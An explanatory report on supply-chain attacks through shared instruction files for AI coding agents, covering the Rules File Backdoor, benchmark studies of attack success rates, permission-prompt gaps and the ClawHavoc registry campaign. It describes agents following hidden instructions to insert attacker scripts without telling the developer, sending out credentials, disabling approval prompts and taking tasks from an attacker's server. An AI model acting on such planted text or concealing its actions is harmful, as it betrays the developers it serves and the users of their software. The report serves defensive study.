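# How people are tricked into installing malicious instruction files for AI agents

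## What are agent instruction files, and how do they pass between strangers?

A coding agent is an AI system that can write code, run commands, edit files and install packages on a computer. Well-known examples are Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Developers guide these agents with instruction files, which are text files that the agent loads. A file might describe a project's conventions or the procedure for a recurring job, such as extracting tables from PDFs. Writing good instruction files takes effort, so developers copy them from each other, and often from strangers.

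Attackers can exploit that habit. A poisoned file is an instruction file that contains, or leads to, instructions that serve an attacker. An attacker who persuades a developer to install one does not need to find a software flaw, because the agent will read the text and act on it with the developer's own access to the machine. Security researchers use the term "social engineering" for attacks that deceive a person rather than break software. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign named ClawHavoc, whose operators spread hundreds of malicious files through one public site. The campaign came to light in February 2026, four months after the file format it exploited first appeared.

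### What happens when an agent starts in a folder

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and describe each as a model plus a harness. The model produces text, and the harness is the ordinary program around it. The harness sends text to the model. When the model responds with a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the job is done. The smallest of the eleven does this in about 100 lines of Python. Many harnesses ask the user for approval before an action (a permission prompt), but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, note that they often skip this for actions they class as low-risk.

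The model starts each session with no memory of the last one. Any project information it needs has to be in the text that the harness sends it, which engineers call the context. Instruction files affect the model by becoming part of that text.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents the order in which the program loads instruction files. When a developer starts it in a folder, it looks for files named CLAUDE.md. It first takes the one that the developer's organization has placed on the machine, if there is one, then the developer's personal file, then those of the project. For the project, it works down from the top of the file system to the current folder and picks up the CLAUDE.md in each directory, so the text nearest the work comes last. It joins all these files end to end and passes the result to the model as a user message, after the system prompt (the vendor's standing text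 about how the agent should behave). The developer's request follows in the same stream of text.

A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads later, when the agent opens a file there. Any CLAUDE.md can also import other files by naming their paths, and those files can import more, up to four steps deep. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's file tries to import something from outside the working folder. It doesn't ask for this approval for files inside the folder, so a developer who clones a stranger's repository and starts work there usually loads the stranger's instructions too.

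### The kinds of file

A rules file sets standing conventions for one project. Cursor reads its rules from a folder called `.cursor/rules`, Copilot from a file called `copilot-instructions.md`, and the agents Windsurf and Cline have their own equivalents. A short one might look like this:

```
# Project rules
- Write new code in Python 3.12.
- Keep database queries in the src/db folder.
- Add a test for every new function.
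- Run the linter before each commit.
```

AGENTS.md does the same job under a name that many agents share. Addy Osmani's *Lesson 15* dates it to August 2025, when OpenAI, Google, Cursor and two smaller companies agreed on a common format. In December 2025 they handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to the format's own site. The file has no required fields. If it lists test commands, the agent will try to run them and fix whatever fails, so a line of prose in a shared file already leads to commands running on the user's machine. CLAUDE.md is Anthropic's version, and Claude Code uses AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md.

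A skill is a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. Rules apply to everything in a project, whereas a skill covers one type of task and the agent loads it only when such a task comes up. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Nine of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined support it. A minimal SKILL.md needs five lines:

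```
---
name: license-header
description: Adds the company license text. Use when creating source files.
---
Copy the text of header.txt to the top of each new source file.
```

Developers also share prompt templates, saved prompts that the user runs by typing a short command. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) distinguishes all of these from hooks. A hook is a command, set in a configuration file, that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as before every file edit, regardless of the model's output. Strictly speaking, hooks are configuration, not guidance. But a plugin can distribute them together with skills and templates, so someone who installs a plugin for one skill may also get commands that run automatically.

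### How a skill loads in stages

A developer may have dozens of skills installed, and loading them all in full would leave little room in the context for the task itself. Destefanis describes a three-stage solution. At the start of a session, the harness shows the model only each skill's name and description, which take up roughly one hundred tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md into the context. If those instructions mention other documents or scripts, the agent opens or runs them when the task calls for it. Normally the agent runs a script without reading it first, and only the script's output enters the context.

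The model judges whether a skill matches by reading text that the skill's author wrote, so the author has considerable influence over when the skill loads. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that nothing checks whether the body of a SKILL.md stays within its description either. Once installed, a skill can use any action open to the agent, including those that its description and header never declared. A skill that offers to extract tables from PDFs may therefore also be able to read the developer's saved passwords and send them over the network.

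A skill's author can list the tools it may use in an optional header field called `allowed-tools`, but the standard does not require agents to honor it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the field when it authorizes actions, but that Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents does not read it, so the same skill can run under different limits in two Anthropic products.

### Why the text carries authority

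In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them. This works because a model takes in one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. Databases once had a similar weakness, where an attacker could type a command into a form and the database would execute it. Programmers fixed that by sending the query and the user's data separately, so that the data is never run as a command. Li and colleagues use this comparison to explain that skills lack such a separation. The author's instructions and the material the skill works on are both natural language, and the model processes them identically.

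Most research on prompt injection concerns its indirect form, which *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes as instructions planted in web pages, emails or retrieved documents that the model handles during a task. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions it finds in a web page, because a web page shouldn't be a source of instructions for an agent. But an agent loads an instruction file in order to follow it, so a rule such as "ignore instructions from outside sources" would disable every legitimate skill along with the malicious ones.

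Models do not follow every line they read. Anthropic tells its users that CLAUDE.md is context, not enforced configuration, and that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two files that contradict each other. The AGENTS.md site says that the file closest to the work should take precedence and that the user's own request overrides everything, but when a harness simply joins the files together, that order holds only if the model applies it. Safety training also helps, and Qu and colleagues report that well-trained models catch openly malicious commands at increasing rates. But a model has to recognize an instruction as harmful to refuse it, and this is difficult because many legitimate skills require actions that look alarming out of context, such as downloading a tool or reading an access key.

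An agent's obedience is dangerous because of the access it has. An agent on a developer's machine usually runs with that developer's permissions, so it can read whatever the developer can read, including the keys to the company's cloud accounts. Li and colleagues also describe how little the user's consent restricts a skill. A person approves a skill once, when installing it, based on its description and perhaps a look at the file. That approval carries over to later sessions and covers drastic actions as well as harmless ones. If the skill's author later rewrites it, the new version inherits the trust given to the old one.

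Earlier extensions for language models were more confined. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran on their makers' servers, could do only what a formal manifest listed, and went through a review before publication. They were also hard to write, and few people used them. Skills are popular largely because anyone who can write a paragraph can write one. A user's exposure depends on the product. According to Li and colleagues, the same SKILL.md runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's cloud service but with full local privileges under Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation.

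### How an instruction file differs from a code package

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they install or depend on. Attackers have long planted malicious packages in npm and PyPI, the public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Instruction files are a new kind of dependency that attackers can use in the same way, and the precautions developers have learned for packages only partly apply to them.

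| | Code package | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Program code | Mostly prose, sometimes with scripts |
| What carries it out | The computer, exactly as written | The model, which turns prose into commands of its own |
| When it takes effect | When a program calls it, or during installation | Once the text enters the model's context |
| Same result each time? | Usually | No; it varies with the model and the task |
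| Existing inspection tools | Scanners for known bad versions and suspicious code | Most code scanners skip prose; scanners for skills are new |

In *SkillGate*, Yang and colleagues emphasize timing. They argue that a code dependency executes only when something calls it, while a skill shapes the agent's behavior from the moment it enters the context. This somewhat understates the risk from packages, since many package managers let a package run a script during installation. Their stronger point is that inspection tools such as Semgrep look for dangerous patterns in source code, and a sentence asking the agent to copy a folder to some address contains no source code. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) similarly observes that a skill with little or no executable code can still have real effects, and that these depend on the host, so the same text can do different things on two machines.

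### The routes between strangers

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) was among the first articles to describe how rules files spread. Developers can find these files in public directories of user-submitted rules, such as cursor.directory. Karliner, of the firm Pillar Security, also lists forum posts that offer a "helpful" file, pull requests (proposed changes to someone else's project) that include one, and starter templates that carry it into each new project. Forks, which are personal copies of a whole repository, include the rules along with the code. Karliner describes these routes to present an attack that Pillar calls the Rules File Backdoor, in which invisible characters hide the malicious text. Pillar sells security products, and the article doesn't measure how often files spread by any of these routes. Still, Karliner persuasively explains that the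 routes work because developers regard such files as harmless configuration and seldom check them before adding them to a project.

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 search of public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The search found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 repositories, and 50.5 percent of the files were byte-for-byte copies of another. Skills have no official package manager, and people reuse them by copying folders. The figure is an imperfect measure of trust between strangers because it includes developers who copy skills between their own projects and misses any copy in which someone changed even one character. Still, copying on this scale means that many repositories contain skills their owners did not write, and nothing in the file itself shows where it came from.

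Companies also publish skills. *@skills* (2026) counts 138 skills in an official repository from Amazon's cloud division, 92 from Google and 13 from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Other repositories, called aggregators, re-host large collections of other people's skills. The two largest aggregators held 21 percent of the 56,245 skills in that study, and the top fifteen repositories held 51 percent. A developer looking for a skill for a Google product may therefore find Google's own version, an aggregator's copy of it and a stranger's alternative, all in the same format.

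Most people now look for skills in a registry, a public site that lists them for others to install. Authors publish directly on ClawHub, which serves users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Sites such as skills.sh and SkillsMP serve users of many agents. Users can often install a skill with one command, such as `npx skills add` followed by the name of a repository, which puts the folder where the agent will look for it. They can also copy the folder by hand or, as the volunteer-maintained list *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* suggests, paste a link to the repository into the agent's chat and ask it to use the skill. The agent then does the setup in the background, and the user may never open the file. The same is true when people paste in ready-made prompts that others have posted online.

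### How large the registries are

Counts go out of date within weeks, so each needs its date.

| Registry | Date | Skills listed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.rest | January 2026 | 25,187 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | January 2026 | 73,193 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Spring 2026 | 631,813 | Qu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | November 2026 | Over 4 million files | Yang and colleagues, *Demystifying Detectors* |
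| ClawHub | February 7, 2026 | 5,705 | *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* |
| ClawHub | March 20, 2026 | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | June 22, 2026 | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | July 14, 2026 | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | November 2026 | At least 85,130 | Yang and colleagues, *Demystifying Detectors* |

The January figures come from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose total of 98,380 was then the largest public snapshot of the field. The later figures don't all count the same thing. SkillsMP's four million is about the number of SKILL.md files that Destefanis and colleagues found on GitHub in July, half of which were duplicates. Its fifty-fold growth since January therefore probably reflects wider coverage of GitHub as well as newly written skills. ClawHub's numbers are easier to interpret because somebody had to publish each entry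 there. They rose almost sixfold in the six weeks to March 20 and have climbed more slowly since. Xiong and Zhang found that 63 percent of the listings visible in June dated from March and April.

SkillsMP can grow so fast because it mostly indexes skills that are hosted elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe how it and skills.rest crawl public GitHub repositories and collect each skill's name, description and location without vetting the skills. Some other registries run automated scanners. SkillsMP presents itself as an independent community project that gathers skills from various sources, and it refers visitors to Anthropic for official ones. Authors don't have to submit a skill for it to be listed. The file stays in the author's repository, where the author can change it after the listing goes up. Li and colleagues note that after a registry removes a skill, copies remain in other repositories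 and on the machines of people who installed it. A developer who picks a skill on SkillsMP is in effect trusting whoever controls the repository behind the listing, and in January 2026 the site was already drawing on 8,909 repositories.

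## What can a poisoned file make an agent do?

In March 2025, the security firm Pillar demonstrated its Rules File Backdoor on two coding agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Karliner explains the Cursor version step by step.

Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that looked like a set of good practices for web pages. They hid a second text in it with characters that an editor does not display. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several such characters, for example to control how neighboring letters join. A person who opens the file sees only the good practices, but the model receives the numbers behind the characters, so it can read both texts.

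The researchers used the hidden text to tell the agent to add a script to web pages and not to mention it to the developer. They presented the script as a security requirement to make a refusal less likely. They then asked Cursor for a simple HTML page. Cursor added a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, so the browser of anyone who opened the page would run whatever code the attacker put there. Cursor's reply did not mention the script.

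Karliner calls the attack "virtually invisible" to developers. That is true of the rules file and the chat, but the extra line is visible to a developer who reads the page's source code before accepting it. Karliner doesn't say how many attempts the researchers made, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. Cursor and GitHub replied that users were responsible for checking.

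Deleting the script from the page does not end the attack, because the harness loads the rules file, including its hidden text, at the start of every session. The file is also part of the project, so colleagues get it when they download the latest version, and their agents load it too. Forks of the project also contain the file, and people who use software built from a fork may run the attacker's script even if they have never used a coding agent.

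### Kinds of harm

The script in Pillar's web page is an example of insecure or backdoored code. An attacker can also make an agent write such code without using an outside site. Karliner gives the example of rules that steer the agent toward weak encryption or a flawed login check. This mainly harms the people who use the finished software.

A poisoned file can make an agent steal credentials, which harms the developer directly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, added a line to a rules file asking for the project's API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach online services, and described the request as a debugging aid. Cursor's agent said it would find the keys and send them to an outside server, then wrote the commands to do so. In another test, the agent had to find stored credentials for Amazon's cloud. It searched the whole disk, narrowed the search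 to the users' home folders and then listed the contents of the right one, so the attacker did not need to know how the machine was organized.

A poisoned file can also lead an agent to run programs from the internet. In the same study, GitHub Copilot downloaded content from the web and used it to change a file that the command line reads whenever it starts. Copilot did not ask the user to confirm that command. Attackers can also do serious damage with the commands already on a machine. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added a false security procedure to a skill for writing Python. An agent that followed it would encrypt the user's documents, send the password to an outside server and delete the originals, which amounts to a ransomware attack.

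A poisoned file can make an agent change settings in ways that cause harm later. Qu and colleagues tested a nine-line script that adds the attacker's server to the places where pip, Python's package installer, looks for packages. Nothing visible happens at first, but a later installation may fetch the attacker's package. This was the only one of their 1,070 poisoned skills that all three models tested in Claude Code executed, and all three treated it as routine setup.

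A poisoned file can also change the agent's own settings. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let text hidden in source files turn off approval for terminal commands. Harmful commands could then run without the developer seeing a permission prompt.

Finally, an attacker can change the agent's goals. *PhantomSkill* (Lin and Yu, 2026) lists "agent manipulation" as one of four possible aims of an attack, alongside credential theft, command execution and destruction. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the skill signs the agent up to a task queue on the attacker's server, and the agent then takes assignments from the attacker. A less noticeable method is to add a recipient to the reports the agent sends.

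### Attacks in prose and attacks in scripts

An attacker can write harmful instructions in the prose of a SKILL.md file or put harmful code in a script in the same folder. The model has to read the prose before acting on it, so it has a chance to refuse. If the harmful code is in a script, the prose may contain only an instruction to run a file converter. Agents normally run scripts without reading them, so the model usually doesn't see the harmful code and can't refuse to run it.

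Schmotz and colleagues found that attacks through scripts succeeded more often than attacks through prose. When the harmful action might be legitimate in some settings, script attacks succeeded 71.8 percent of the time and prose attacks 53.8 percent. For openly harmful actions, the figures were 62.8 and 53.7 percent. In many of the successful script attacks, the model ran the script without checking it first.

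Lin and Yu found a wider gap with a newer model, GPT-5.5, running in Cursor. It followed none of the malicious instructions in prose, but openly malicious scripts succeeded in 46.3 percent of trials and disguised ones in 58.8 percent. In the same editor, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 93.3 percent of the openly malicious scripts, and only 3.3 percent of the attacks succeeded, whether or not the code was disguised. Models can therefore inspect scripts effectively, but a model that resists malicious prose won't necessarily do so.

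Qu and colleagues studied an attack that falls between the two. They placed harmful code inside the worked examples of a skill's documentation, without any instruction to run it. Agents model their own code on such examples, so they may copy the harmful part and run it as their own work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, direct instructions failed in all 1,070 cases, but 25 of the 1,070 poisoned examples (2.3 percent) ran.

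### How often agents comply

Several groups have measured whether agents obey poisoned files by installing the files, giving the agent an ordinary task and recording what it does. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with the toll-road operator Transurban and tested the two agents available to its engineers.

| Test | Cases | Agents | Permissions | Successful attacks |
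|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 314 malicious instructions in rules files | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Cursor's automatic choice of model | All commands approved in advance | 41–84% |
| Schmotz and colleagues, February 2026 | 202 pairs of a malicious instruction and a task | Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with their makers' models | Default configuration, with and without a written security policy | Openly harmful: 8.5–68.3%; ambiguous, without a policy: 41–79% |
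| Qu and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,070 poisoned skills | Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, with five models | Each agent's own safeguards | 2.3–27.1% executed |
| Zhuang and colleagues, May 2026 | 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks | Eight models, alone or in Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw | Sandbox with simulated outside services | 19–82% |
| Yang and colleagues, August 2026 | 2,826 poisoned skills, 5,629 completed runs | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash; Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus | All actions approved in advance | Gemini CLI about 96%; Qwen Code 72–74% |

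Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, appears near both ends of this range. It executed 4.2 percent of the skills that Qu and colleagues gave it, while about 96 percent of attacks on it succeeded in the August test by Yang and colleagues. The two groups used different Gemini models and different methods. Qu and colleagues hid harmful code in examples and counted an execution only if the code ran. Yang and colleagues presented each harmful command as a required setup step and told the agent to look through the project's files for skills before it began. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent only said it would run the command.

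Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since a real attacker could use subtler methods. This is reasonable for an agent that has full permissions and has already read the skill. But their tests removed the permission prompt and the chance that the skill never loads, both of which protect ordinary users. Three language models judged the runs by majority vote, but on Qwen Code they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. The researchers added automatic checks and compared the final labels with those of human reviewers, who had not seen the automatic ones. Agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

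By contrast, the figures from Qu and colleagues understate how often poisoned code runs, because they divided by all 1,070 attempts, including those that ended in a technical failure. In Codex with GPT-5.4, 61 percent of attempts ended that way. Poisoned code ran in 3.8 percent of all attempts, but in nearly 10 percent of those without a technical failure. For the model MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, an open-source agent, the figures were 25.5 and 72 percent.

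In the 2025 rules-file tests, which used a tool named AIShellJack, an attack could count as successful even if the agent carried out only part of the intended command. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 339 results by hand and found that 89.6 percent of the successful attacks had run in full, so counting partial runs inflated the success rate only modestly. They drew the malicious commands from a public collection that security teams use to test their defenses, which covered 70 known attack techniques. In Cursor's automatic mode, commands that explored the machine succeeded 91 percent of the time, and commands that sent data out succeeded 56 percent of the time. Their 2026 article repeats these results without new runs, so the two publications count as one experiment.

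### Which models refused

The lowest attack success rates come mostly from Anthropic's Claude models, but some Claude models have much higher rates. When Schmotz and colleagues tested openly harmful instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5 percent of them, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9 percent and GPT-5.2 18.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 62.2 percent and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5, although in different tests. In Claude Code it refused 86 percent of the skills from Qu and colleagues, and it blocked 56 of the 91 malicious tasks in AgentTrap.

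Other models in AgentTrap rarely refused. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 carried out 75 of the 91 attacks and blocked five, while GLM 5.1 carried out 73 and blocked ten. Both were given simple tools and had no harness of their own. Zhuang and colleagues explain that these models often treated the harmful step as part of the normal procedure and completed the visible task correctly, so the skill appeared to the user to have worked.

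A model that resists obvious attacks can still carry out disguised ones. Claude Haiku resisted the openly harmful instructions better than any other model in *Skill-Inject*. In AgentTrap, where the harmful step looks like a normal part of the job, a Claude Haiku model running in Claude Code carried out 72 of the 91 attacks and blocked three.

An attack can also fail without the agent detecting anything wrong. Yang and colleagues found explicit safety refusals in only 1.99 percent of all runs. In most failed attacks, the agent overlooked the malicious setup step or mentioned it without committing to run it. Qwen Code declined the step as irrelevant to the task in about a tenth of the failed attacks against it, a useful habit even when the agent doesn't suspect malice. AIShellJack reported a similar pattern for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest attack success rate in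 that study. In 45 percent of its tests, the agent ran commands for the legitimate task and none of the attacker's. This kind of protection is fragile because a later version that follows project files more diligently could lose it.

### What changed the result

The harness made a large difference. In the AIShellJack tests, attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1 percent of the time in Cursor and 52.2 percent in GitHub Copilot. Qu and colleagues saw GLM-4.7 execute 26 poisoned skills in Claude Code and 290 in OpenHands, which then relied on the model's own training for protection. The harness appears to have mattered for Sonnet 4.6 too, since its total rose from 25 executions in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the harness hardly matters for a well-trained model, because only five skills that Sonnet had refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. After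 they reported the problem, the OpenHands developers added a warning that files from a repository are untrusted. In a retest of three attacks that had worked, the agent refused all three.

A fuller harness can also increase the danger. Sonnet 4.6 carried out 17 of the AgentTrap attacks with simple tools and 33 in Claude Code, although it also blocked more of them in Claude Code. With simple tools, 39 of the 91 runs showed no evidence of the attack, compared with none in Claude Code. Apart from two runs that the judges could not classify, the agent in Claude Code always reached the malicious part of the skill and then either recognized it or carried it out.

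The wording of the malicious instruction mattered more than the wording of the user's request. When Liu and colleagues tested 20 attacks in Cursor, 15 to 19 still worked after they rephrased the developer's request or replaced it with a different task. When they removed the language that made the harmful command compulsory, at most one worked. Cursor was evidently not running every command in a rules file, but an attacker can keep adjusting the text until it succeeds. Schmotz and colleagues tried each openly harmful instruction at five different places in the skill file. For GPT-5.2, 38.9 percent worked in at least one place, compared with 18.3 percent for single attempts on a somewhat different set of instructions. For Haiku 4.5, the extra attempts made no difference.

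Explicitly forbidding an action made agents less likely to carry it out, but did not reliably stop them. *Skill-Inject* includes instructions that are harmful only in some circumstances, such as one to back up each presentation to a central server. This is good practice if the company owns the server, but it leaks confidential documents if an attacker does. Across three models, agents followed such instructions 46.8 percent of the time when they had no security policy, and 26.1 percent when a policy explicitly forbade the action. Adding a supporting sentence to the skill's short description raised the latter figure to 43.7 percent. When the company's policy approved the action, agents carried it out only 43.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than with no policy.

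Attacks that resembled routine setup were especially likely to succeed. In Qu and colleagues' test, 18 of the 25 malicious skills that Sonnet 4.6 executed in Claude Code changed package sources or other configuration. Sonnet executed none of the skills that tried to open a remote connection for the attacker or break out of a protected container. Zhuang and colleagues also found that attacks often succeeded when they altered configuration or connected services, and that defenses were better against hidden text and obvious prompt injection. Developers regularly ask agents to edit configuration files, so the edit itself gives little sign of an attack.

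### What permission prompts leave open

In two of the five tests, every action was approved in advance, so they don't show how much an ordinary permission prompt would help. Liu and colleagues tested one limit of such prompts by asking the agent to write a harmful command into the project's source code instead of running it in the terminal. In 277 of 314 cases, the resulting code contained the malicious pattern. It would take effect when the developer next ran the program, a routine step that would not look like approving an attack.

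In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined permission checks more directly. They traced the code of eleven open-source agents to find routes by which text in a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or overwriting a file. By running test skills containing a harmless marker, they confirmed 104 routes through which a skill's author could cause an unwanted effect. When they pasted the same text into the chat as an ordinary message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. The attacks worked more often when the text was installed as a skill, partly because some harnesses include an instruction for the model to follow a matching skill.

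Eight of the agents had approval settings that applied to 89 of these attacks. Wang and colleagues turned on the strictest settings that still let the agents run unattended, and 31 of the 89 attacks still worked. Some operations never went through the approval check, and others were missing from its rules. OpenClaw had a setting that automatically trusted programs bundled with an installed skill. Approval stopped attacks when the check covered the operation and the agent consulted it.

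The same researchers then installed 633 real skills from SkillsMP, ClawHub and official repositories. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1 percent), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation along one of the vulnerable routes they had audited. This figure measures how often real skills use a route that an attacker could also use, not how many skills are malicious. A harmless skill that has the agent run a code formatter may use the same route as one that steals passwords. The rate may differ in everyday work, because every run used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a generic request. To check that attackers could exploit these routes, Wang and colleagues made small changes to local copies of skills that had used them. They turned 15 into complete attacks, with results including stolen credentials and an attacker's code running on the test machine.

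## How are people persuaded to install a malicious skill?

The best-documented attack took place in January and February 2026 on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. In the last week of January, the developers renamed the agent twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, lists the renaming among the reasons the attack spread, because users lost track of which accounts and sites were official.

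### The ClawHavoc campaign

On January 27, a ClawHub user called aslaep123 published a skill named polymarket-traiding-bot, supposedly for trading on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. More uploads followed over the next two days, including one for the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and one for tracking trends on Reddit. *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), by OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious open-source software, counts 28 malicious skills from those three days.

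A much larger wave ran from January 31 to February 2. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386 skills in OpenSourceMalware's table of malicious authors. It repeatedly uploaded the same skills under names with different random endings, including 28 copies of an automatic updater. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, explains that flooding a registry this way gets a payload onto as many machines as possible before anyone detects it.

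The security firm Koi (2026) made the attack public on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, had checked all 2,857 skills then on the site. They judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. Koi counts three of the January uploads separately because they used a different fake tool, although their Mac version fetched malware from the same server. OpenSourceMalware treats the two waves as one operation, and the shared server supports this, but Antiy considers the relationships between the accounts unresolved.

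| Theme | Skills, by Koi's count | What they offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency tools | 111 | Wallets, wallet trackers, tips on what large investors buy |
| YouTube tools | 57 | Video summaries, thumbnails, downloads |
| Finance and social media | 51 | Yahoo Finance data, trends on X |
| Polymarket bots | 34 | Automated betting |
| Imitations of ClawHub's own tool | 29 | Managing skills from the command line |
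| Automatic updaters | 28 | Keeping software current |
| Google Workspace | 17 | Access to Gmail, Calendar, Sheets and Drive |
| Ethereum fee trackers | 15 | Alerts about transaction costs |
| Lost-bitcoin finders | 3 | Searches for abandoned funds |

These categories add up to 345, ten more than the campaign's total, so the counts are approximate.

The skills were mostly documentation. In the first wave, it described the tool's supposed functions in 500 to 700 lines, which Antiy suspects the attackers generated with AI. It also contained a fake prerequisite, an invented setup step that leads the user or the agent to run malware. According to this step, the skill would not work without a helper program, such as "AuthTool" or "openclaw-agent". Some attackers put this warning in a large box and repeated it in the setup and troubleshooting sections.

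The instructions sent Windows users to a password-protected archive on GitHub, with the password printed next to the link. Koi explains that the password kept antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents. Mac users were sent to a text-sharing site with a command to paste into Terminal, the program for typing commands to the computer. The command displayed a harmless-looking web address, then fetched a program from the attackers' server.

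On Macs, that program was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies browser and system passwords, chat sessions, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. OpenSourceMalware identified its own sample as NovaStealer, but VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) and analyses by Trend Micro and Antiy identified the samples they examined as Atomic Stealer, as Koi did. The Windows archive contained a trojan that recorded keystrokes.

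The attackers made little effort to hide the setup step. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes, and many files had the harmful command in plain text in the first paragraph.

### The registry's response

OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times about the malicious skills. Even after Steinberger replied, most of the skills were still in the public GitHub repository that backs the registry. By February 5, ClawHub had taken down most of the listings, although Antiy found 60 malicious skills from another publisher still available.

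Steinberger also added a way for users to report a skill. According to The Hacker News (2026), the site automatically hid any skill with more than three reports and let each user have up to 20 reports open at a time. This works against a single bad skill but poorly against mass copying. Hiding all 335 ClawHavoc skills would have taken 1,340 reports, or 67 users with 20 open reports each. Publishers also needed a GitHub account at least one week old, which delays an attacker by a week at most.

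On February 7, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill published on ClawHub. The registry would block skills flagged as malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and repeat the scan daily. OpenClaw cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet" against harmful requests in ordinary language. Malicious uploads continued, and by February 16 Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824. Some of the newer ones posed as security scanners.

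### Downloads and infections

The firms that analyzed the campaign reported downloads, but none published a count of infected machines. OpenSourceMalware put hightower6eu's total at almost 7,000 downloads, and the 60 skills that Antiy found still online had 14,285. One imitation of ClawHub's own tool had 7,743 when Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* described it.

Downloading a skill only puts its files on a machine. If the skill uses a fake prerequisite, the malware arrives when the person or the agent carries out the setup step, and the attack may still fail. In Trend Micro's analysis, the Mac's security check rejected the program, and the malware still needed the user to type a password. But in the version Koi traced, the installation script removed the marking that normally triggers the Mac's check.

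Download counts also include researchers and automated tools. They can be too low as well, because they leave out anyone who got the skill elsewhere, and Trend Micro found copies on SkillsMP, skills.sh and GitHub. AppleInsider reported that users followed the links and ran the commands, and Antiy's timeline mentions infected Windows and Mac users without giving a number. The campaign therefore probably had victims, but its success rate is unknown. The explanations of why the lures work come from researchers who studied the files, not from interviews with victims.

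### A setup step that looks routine

Much of the software that developers use requires them to install something else first. *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) describes a "Twitter" skill that was the most downloaded on ClawHub at the time. It began with a "required dependency" called openclaw-core, whose installation links looked like ordinary documentation links but led to password-stealing malware. Meller, who writes for the password-manager company 1Password, argues that people have learned to follow setup steps quickly and don't expect a text document to be dangerous.

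Attackers had already used this trick on web pages. In an attack called ClickFix, which became common in 2024, a page shows visitors a fake problem and tells them to fix it by copying and running a command. OpenSourceMalware calls the AuthTool step ClawHub's version of ClickFix. Trend Micro notes that the operators of Atomic Stealer used ClickFix pages, then pirated Mac software and manipulated chatbot answers, before they turned to skills.

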